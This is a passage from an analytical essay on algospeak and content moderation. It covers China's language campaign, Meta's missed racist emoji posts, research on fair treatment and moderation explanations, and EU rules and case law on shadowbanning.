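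### When the disguise becomes the offence

A year earlier, on 11 October 2024, the regulator announced a campaign with the Ministry of Education to "standardise" language online. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the notice, which targets people who distort the sound, shape or meaning of words, invent slang and stale memes, or overuse obscure expressions. The campaign concentrates on prominent places such as trending lists, home pages and recommended posts, so it is not a blanket ban on wordplay.

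Jiang (2024), in *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online*, reported for the state-run China Daily that the campaign's stated purpose was to create a healthy environment for children. In its statement *China*, the writers' organisation PEN International instead interprets the campaign as an attack on the code words that people use to get around censorship. The text of the notice would fit either purpose, because the same homophone can be a teenager's joke or a way past a filter. Many Chinese users thought the government had caused the problem. The human rights group HRIC (2024) reports their complaint that censors and platforms had blocked so many words that people had to use homophones and abbreviations.

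If the users are right, the campaign punishes people for adapting to earlier restrictions. It also means a platform may allow a plain word but penalise its disguised form. The film narrators in Zhao's study, who put Latin letters into harmless words like "elf", would be safer writing normally if the rumours about plain words are false. Someone who believes the rumours now risks a penalty, as they see it, whether they write the word plainly or disguise it.

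The campaign also makes the codes harder to interpret, because a fall in homophones after October 2024 could mean either that people had less to hide or that using homophones had become more dangerous.

### Abuse that moderators missed

Coded wording can also lead an investigator to a rule that has the right target but is badly enforced. In May 2025, a Facebook user in Brazil posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and captioned the video with a monkey emoji. The same month, an Instagram user in Ireland posted a video condemning racist abuse of a Black woman in the street. A commenter wrote that they looked forward to having "glorious fun" with all the monkeys out there, using the emoji instead of the word.

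Meta's rules expressly forbid comparing Black people to monkeys. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) reports that one classifier rated the Brazilian post harmless, and that the system took no action on the Irish comment because it could not confidently identify the language, which was English. Seventy-four people reported the two posts, but Meta did not prioritize the reports for human review. When some of these people appealed, human moderators left both posts up. Meta removed them only in July, after the Board had chosen the cases.

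The Board describes the emojis as algospeak, though the insult is much older than automated moderation, and the people who posted them may have used a picture because it was convenient. Whatever their intention, the emoji in the Irish comment appears exactly where the forbidden word would have been. It does point to a real restriction, but the restriction is reasonable, so the emoji is not evidence of overreach.

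Meta told the Board that a technical fault had sent the Brazilian post to a moderator who didn't know Portuguese. This part of the explanation resembles what BSR found in Arabic. Moderators who can't properly read a post may remove an innocent one or leave up an abusive one.

Blocking the emoji would not solve the problem. The Board looked at the most popular public posts containing it over a year and found that most showed actual monkeys, memes or pranks. Some people used it to draw attention to racism, and some users who appeared to be Black used it jokingly about themselves. A filter that removed all these posts would repeat the mistake Meta made with #AlAqsa.

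Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritize explicit hateful conduct to avoid wrongful removals. Since January 2025, it has also relied more on user reports, including for posts with the emoji. This should protect people who use the emoji innocently, but targets of abuse must depend on someone at Meta reading the reports.

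## Evidence on legitimacy: notice, reasons, appeal and trust

An error rate can't show whether a platform made its decisions legitimately. If a platform secretly demoted 1,000 videos and independent reviewers later agreed with every decision, the creators would still have had no chance to object, and nobody outside the company could have known at the time that the decisions were correct.

An authority can be legitimate in two senses. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if the people under it accept that it is entitled to their obedience, which researchers can study through surveys and behaviour. It is legitimate in the normative sense if it meets certain standards, such as publishing its rules, giving reasons, keeping penalties proportionate and hearing appeals. An authority can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Users may accept a company's authority because they have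 never noticed that it secretly demotes posts, and a spammer may reject the authority of a company that meets all these standards.

### Fair treatment and later rule-breaking

The psychologist Tom Tyler's procedural justice theory is the best-known account of why people accept authority. It holds that people judge the process behind a decision separately from the decision itself, and accept unwelcome decisions more readily if the process seems fair. A process seems fair when people can give their side, the rules are neutral and consistent, and the authority treats people with respect and shows signs of meaning well. Studies of police and courts support the theory. It may apply less well online, because fair treatment matters to people partly as a sign that a group values them, and many users don't think of TikTok as a group they belong to.

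Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, surveyed people whom Twitter had recently made delete a tweet for hateful conduct, abuse or promoting self-harm. Twitter showed 186,405 of them an invitation, and 10,487 started the survey. The researchers then matched the answers to Twitter's records of each person's violations over the next 90 days.

People who thought the process had been fair were less likely to break the rules again, but the difference was small. The paper gives the standardised coefficient as −0.05 in one place and −0.07 in another. Since 22% of respondents broke a rule again, a fairness rating one standard deviation higher corresponds to a reoffending rate about two or three percentage points lower. The model, which also included past violations, explained 3% of the variation in reoffending. The survey can't show that fair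 treatment caused the difference, because people who already intended to follow the rules may have judged Twitter more generously.

People's ratings of the process, such as whether Twitter had explained its decision and listened to them, predicted their overall judgement of fairness better than whether they agreed with the decision (coefficients of 0.52 and 0.35). That judgement correlated most strongly with feeling respected and understanding the reason for the decision.

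An experiment on Facebook provides better evidence of cause. Researchers randomly chose some people whose posts Facebook had removed and taught them about the rules over the following week, according to *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from Yale Law School's Social Media Governance Initiative, which Katsaros directs. These people then broke the rules less often, an effect the guide describes as small but significant, and submitted fewer appeals. The guide treats the fall in appeals as a success, but people may have appealed less either because they understood why Facebook had removed their posts or because they thought appealing was pointless.

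### What explanations change

Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities and often explain removals in public, so researchers can study explanations without the company's help. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed users whose posts had been removed and found that 37% did not understand why. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

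Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, linked explanations for removals to users' later behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. According to SMGI, they estimated that explaining every removal could reduce the likelihood of further removals by 20%. Explanations in full comments worked better than short labels, and it made no difference whether a person or a bot gave them. The study was observational, and moderators may take more trouble to explain removals to people who seem likely to listen. If so, explaining every removal would achieve less than the estimate suggests.

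In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million Reddit moderation events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each user from 0 to 1 on self-censorship, meaning an unusually sharp drop in posting, and on resistance, meaning an unusually high rate of further moderation. Users who showed neither counted as compliant. Self-censorship was lowest after messages from bots. It averaged 0.07 higher after messages from a named moderator and 0.085 higher after messages from a shared "modteam" account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users see a bot as impersonal and rule-bound, but can't easily tell whether a shared account is a person or a bot, so an appeal feels impossible.

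Bots also handled less sensitive matters. More than half of their messages were about things like an account being too new, compared with about 15% of messages from named moderators, and few people feel judged by a rule like that. The gap in resistance appeared in every category of violation, however, and was wider for harmful or illegal content. Zhou and colleagues also found that longer messages went with more resistance, especially after serious violations, which seems to conflict with SMGI's advice to avoid brief explanations. But moderators may write longer messages to people who are already arguing.

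None of these studies measured coded wording. Those that tracked later rule-breaking counted only detected violations, so they would count successful evasion as good behaviour, as would the Facebook study of deleted comments. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when people keep posting after an explanation, it is unclear whether they have accepted the norm or found a way around it.

Undetected evasion could bias the results in either direction. Suppose that explanations reduce the number of users who lose another post from 200 to 160. If 20 of those 40 users have only learned which word to disguise, half of the apparent improvement is evasion. The Twitter survey could understate the link between perceived unfairness and rule-breaking, because people who felt unfairly treated may have been quicker to adopt coded language, which would have hidden some of their later violations.

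The content of the explanation probably matters too. A bereaved brother who is told that his post was removed because it encourages suicide can see that the platform misread it and appeal, but if he is told that it was removed because it contains the word "suicide", he learns which word to respell. Researchers could test this on Reddit by counting altered spellings in people's posts before and after they receive each kind of explanation.

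Even if nobody were evading the rules, fewer violations would not prove that people accept them, because fear can also reduce violations. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that when Facebook automatically deleted a comment in a short thread, other people in the thread also broke the rules less. They may have been frightened or had less to be angry about, but Facebook was treating them no more fairly than before.

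### Standards for demotion

Algospeak is most often a response to unannounced demotion, which is hard to defend by most published standards. *The Santa Clara Principles*, which fourteen civil liberties and digital rights groups revised in 2020 and 2021, ask companies to explain, with examples, what they will remove and what they will only demote. Under the principles, a company should tell users when it acts against a post, which clause the post broke and how it detected the violation. Users should be able to appeal to a person who took no part in the original decision. The published rules should list any exceptions to notice, such as for spam or malware.

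Twelve large companies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Twitter, had endorsed the principles before this revision extended them to demotion. The endorsements therefore don't show that the companies had agreed to announce demotions.

Secret demotion fails the standard of notice, and therefore the standard of appeal, because people can't contest a decision they don't know about. In *An end to shadow banning?*, a legal analysis of the EU's Digital Services Act, Leerssen (2023) argues that platforms use demotion largely for lawful posts that fall just short of breaking a rule, so the most doubtful cases receive the least scrutiny. This counts against the defense that demotion is a mild penalty and needs fewer safeguards, although the principles do allow companies to prioritize appeals against removals and suspensions.

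The Act turns most of these standards into legal duties. Article 14 requires platforms to publish their restrictions in clear language and to apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately. Article 17 requires them to give reasons for demoting content and to disclose whether software was involved, and Article 20 gives users the right to complain. If a platform demotes a European creator's video for the word "suicide", it should therefore tell her so.

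She may still struggle to learn the rule in advance. Leerssen expects Article 14 to help little with this, because no contract covers every case and classifiers work from statistical patterns that may bear no relation to the written policy. Facebook's software once judged a picture of onions to be overtly sexual, which nobody could have predicted from a rule about nudity. He thinks published terms are more useful afterwards, as a standard for correcting mistakes, but only if the platform tells the user it has acted.

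*The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024) describes the first court ruling on these duties that Leerssen knew of. It concerned Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic who criticised a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material in a post on X in late 2023. Other users then told him that his account no longer appeared in search suggestions. X answered his emails after a month with a general statement about its policies. In January 2024, X's lawyers admitted that his posts about the law had triggered a restriction, which X had since reversed.

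In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract with Mekić and its duty to give reasons. X had argued that its terms let it change what the service offered, but the court held that the clause was not binding under consumer law. X also argued that explaining every such action would be disproportionate. The court found no basis for that exception in the Digital Services Act. Mekić received the $1.87 of his subscription fee that he had asked for.

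X restricted Mekić's account by mistake, and it separately breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act by not giving him reasons. Mekić was unusually well placed to challenge this. He had over 20,000 followers, knew the law, and had lost his place in search suggestions, which anyone can check by typing a name. Users have no similar way to check whether their posts have been demoted in a feed. Leerssen wrote in 2024 that major platforms seriously neglected the duty to give reasons. The Act doesn't apply in the United States, where most of the TikTok creators interviewed by Klug, Steen and Yurechko lived.

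The law also has to define demotion, since every ranked feed puts some posts below others. Leerssen proposes a workable test based on Facebook's description of its feed. One part of the system predicts how much each post will interest a user, and another lowers the scores of posts that resemble content such as clickbait or hate speech. The second step is demotion, and a platform can report it. But platforms can also change how they measure interest. Facebook once reduced the value of the "angry" reaction to zero because it was associated with low-quality posts and disinformation, which affected many posts without demoting any in the legal sense.

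Platforms do not have to notify a creator individually when her views collapse for that reason, and to her the collapse looks just like a shadowban. Leerssen therefore expects suspicion to continue even if platforms obey the law perfectly. Widespread algospeak in Europe would not, by itself, show that platforms were breaking Article 17.

### The case for secrecy and house rules

Platforms have a reasonable argument for keeping some moderation secret. Techdirt, an American technology blog, explains that forums invented shadowbanning to deal with trolls who posted only to provoke a reaction. Trolls who were banned openly opened new accounts, but if the forum hid their posts from everyone else, they saw no replies and might lose interest. A similar argument applies to code words, because a drug dealer who is notified whenever the filter catches a spelling can keep trying others until one works.

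This is a stronger argument than the usual one against publishing detailed rules, since it applies to notice itself. But it justifies secrecy towards people trying to defeat the system, whereas the sex educators and bereaved relatives who receive the same treatment mostly want to know what they may say. The Act allows an exception only for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which would cover a fake-pill advertiser but not a troll. Leerssen considers this too rigid. He suggests that lawmakers could take account of repeated violations, new accounts or the seriousness of the rule, and could sometimes require notice without a full explanation. An established creator could then learn that a platform had demoted her video, even if it didn't tell her which words had raised the score.

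Leerssen is sceptical of how much secrecy platforms need. Outsiders can't test the claim that secrecy stops abuse, and it also spares companies bad publicity. For example, until 2018 YouTube creators usually couldn't tell whether the company had demonetised a particular video. When YouTube began showing this for each video, many creators complained publicly of inconsistency and discrimination, while others moved to different platforms or asked their viewers for donations. This was unpleasant for YouTube, but people were now arguing about specific decisions, which they can't do when the only sign of a penalty is a month of poor results.

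Platforms also say that they are private companies with their own house rules. A forum about knitting may ban all discussion of suicide, and nobody has a right to an audience there. This is a good answer to the claim that every lawful post deserves equal distribution, but not to complaints about secrecy, because a company that is free to choose its rules can still tell people what they are. The freedom to make rules also does not guarantee that people will respect them. Katsaros and colleagues point out that courts and police have inherent legitimacy as arms of the state, which a private company may be unable to reproduce.

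Advertisers also have a legitimate interest. A holiday company can reasonably refuse to place its advertisement beside a video about suicide, and a platform that ignored this would lose money. But that justifies removing the advertisement, not hiding the video from its creator's followers. In practice the two actions are hard to separate, because a platform has little incentive to recommend a video that earns it nothing. A platform that demotes videos for this reason could say so, which would let creators decide whether the subject was worth the loss.

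European law already gives some speakers more protection than others. According to a written answer published by the European Parliament, since August 2025 the largest platforms have had to give media organisations reasons, and 24 hours to reply, before restricting their content under the platforms' own terms. If TikTok flagged a report on drug policy by a broadcaster such as Deutsche Welle, the broadcaster could reply before any restriction, whereas a sex educator with as many viewers could complain only after the decision.

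### Saying the plain word

People who write "unalive" may be extending the control they are trying to escape. In his October 2026 essay, Dash argues that platforms have trained a generation to censor itself, so that people now say "he unalived himself" even in spoken conversation, which no algorithm moderates. Using the code word spreads the supposed rule rather than challenging it, because everyone who reads the word learns the rule, including people who have never had a post removed.

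Algospeak also harms readers, because disguised spellings get past the filters they have set up for themselves. Dash accepts content warnings, and abbreviations such as "SA" for sexual assault, because they help people choose what to see. Readers' own filters have the best claim to legitimacy of any that code words defeat, since the people they affect chose the blocked words and can change them at any time. A survivor who has blocked "rape" loses that protection when strangers disguise the word to avoid a platform filter that may not exist.

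Dash's remedy is to say what you mean, see where the platforms push back, and protest loudly if they do. Creators tell him that plain words will lose them followers or advertising income, and he replies, "Okay, what if they do?" He suggests they build an audience on newsletters, podcasts and blogs, where nobody can demote them.

That is easier for an established writer with his own website than for someone who lives off TikTok. The creator in the earlier invented example expected each plain post to cost her $10 more than a coded one. If she makes 100 videos a year, she would expect following Dash's advice to cost her $1,000 a year. Most of the benefit would go to other people, such as readers whose filters would work again and creators who would learn from her results. Dash urges creators to form alliances, and if many switched together, none would have to complain about a penalty alone,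 but each would still prefer that somebody else went first.

Dash admits that her fears may be exaggerated, which weakens his claim that billionaires are deciding which words everyone may use. If no platform penalises "suicide", nobody imposed "unalive" on the people who use it, and they are enforcing a rumour on one another. If the platforms' secrecy kept that rumour alive, they would still be partly responsible for failing to inform people, but that would not amount to a plan to silence them.

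The BBC's report on forbidden words, reposted by QOSHE, notes that many users know the code makes them sound ridiculous but feel they have no choice. They could use the ordinary words, but they can't calculate the consequences. A platform could reduce that uncertainty far more easily than its users can, by telling them reliably when it has demoted a post and when it hasn't.

### Distrust and unlearnable rules

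Algospeak is fairly direct evidence about legitimacy in the sociological sense, at least when people use it for speech they believe the rules allow. Someone who disguises a permitted word doesn't trust the platform to apply its own rules. Douyin's vice president said that ordinary users could write "money", but film narrators went on disguising it, either because they had not heard the assurance or because they did not believe it.

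Both distrust and trust can be misplaced. A pro-anorexia group may distrust moderators who are treating it fairly. Zhou and colleagues warn that companies could use research like theirs to write messages that keep people posting without making moderation any fairer. If Meta had sent a courteous, well-explained notice with every removal for the word "shaheed", more people might have accepted the removals, but the blanket rule would have been just as overbroad.

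Code words can help an investigator find rules that people can't learn. If sex educators who have read TikTok's guidelines still can't tell whether "vulva" is safe to use, and so disguise it, TikTok has probably failed to make its rules clear. But users' ignorance of the rules doesn't by itself show that the rules are unclear, because some users haven't read them. In the Twitter survey, a quarter of people who had broken a rule within the past month and been notified by Twitter either believed that it had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure. Of those who knew about the rules, more than a fifth had never read them. Someone who has never opened the guidelines may write "unalive", as may someone who has read them without finding an answer, but only the second has grounds to complain that the rule is unclear.
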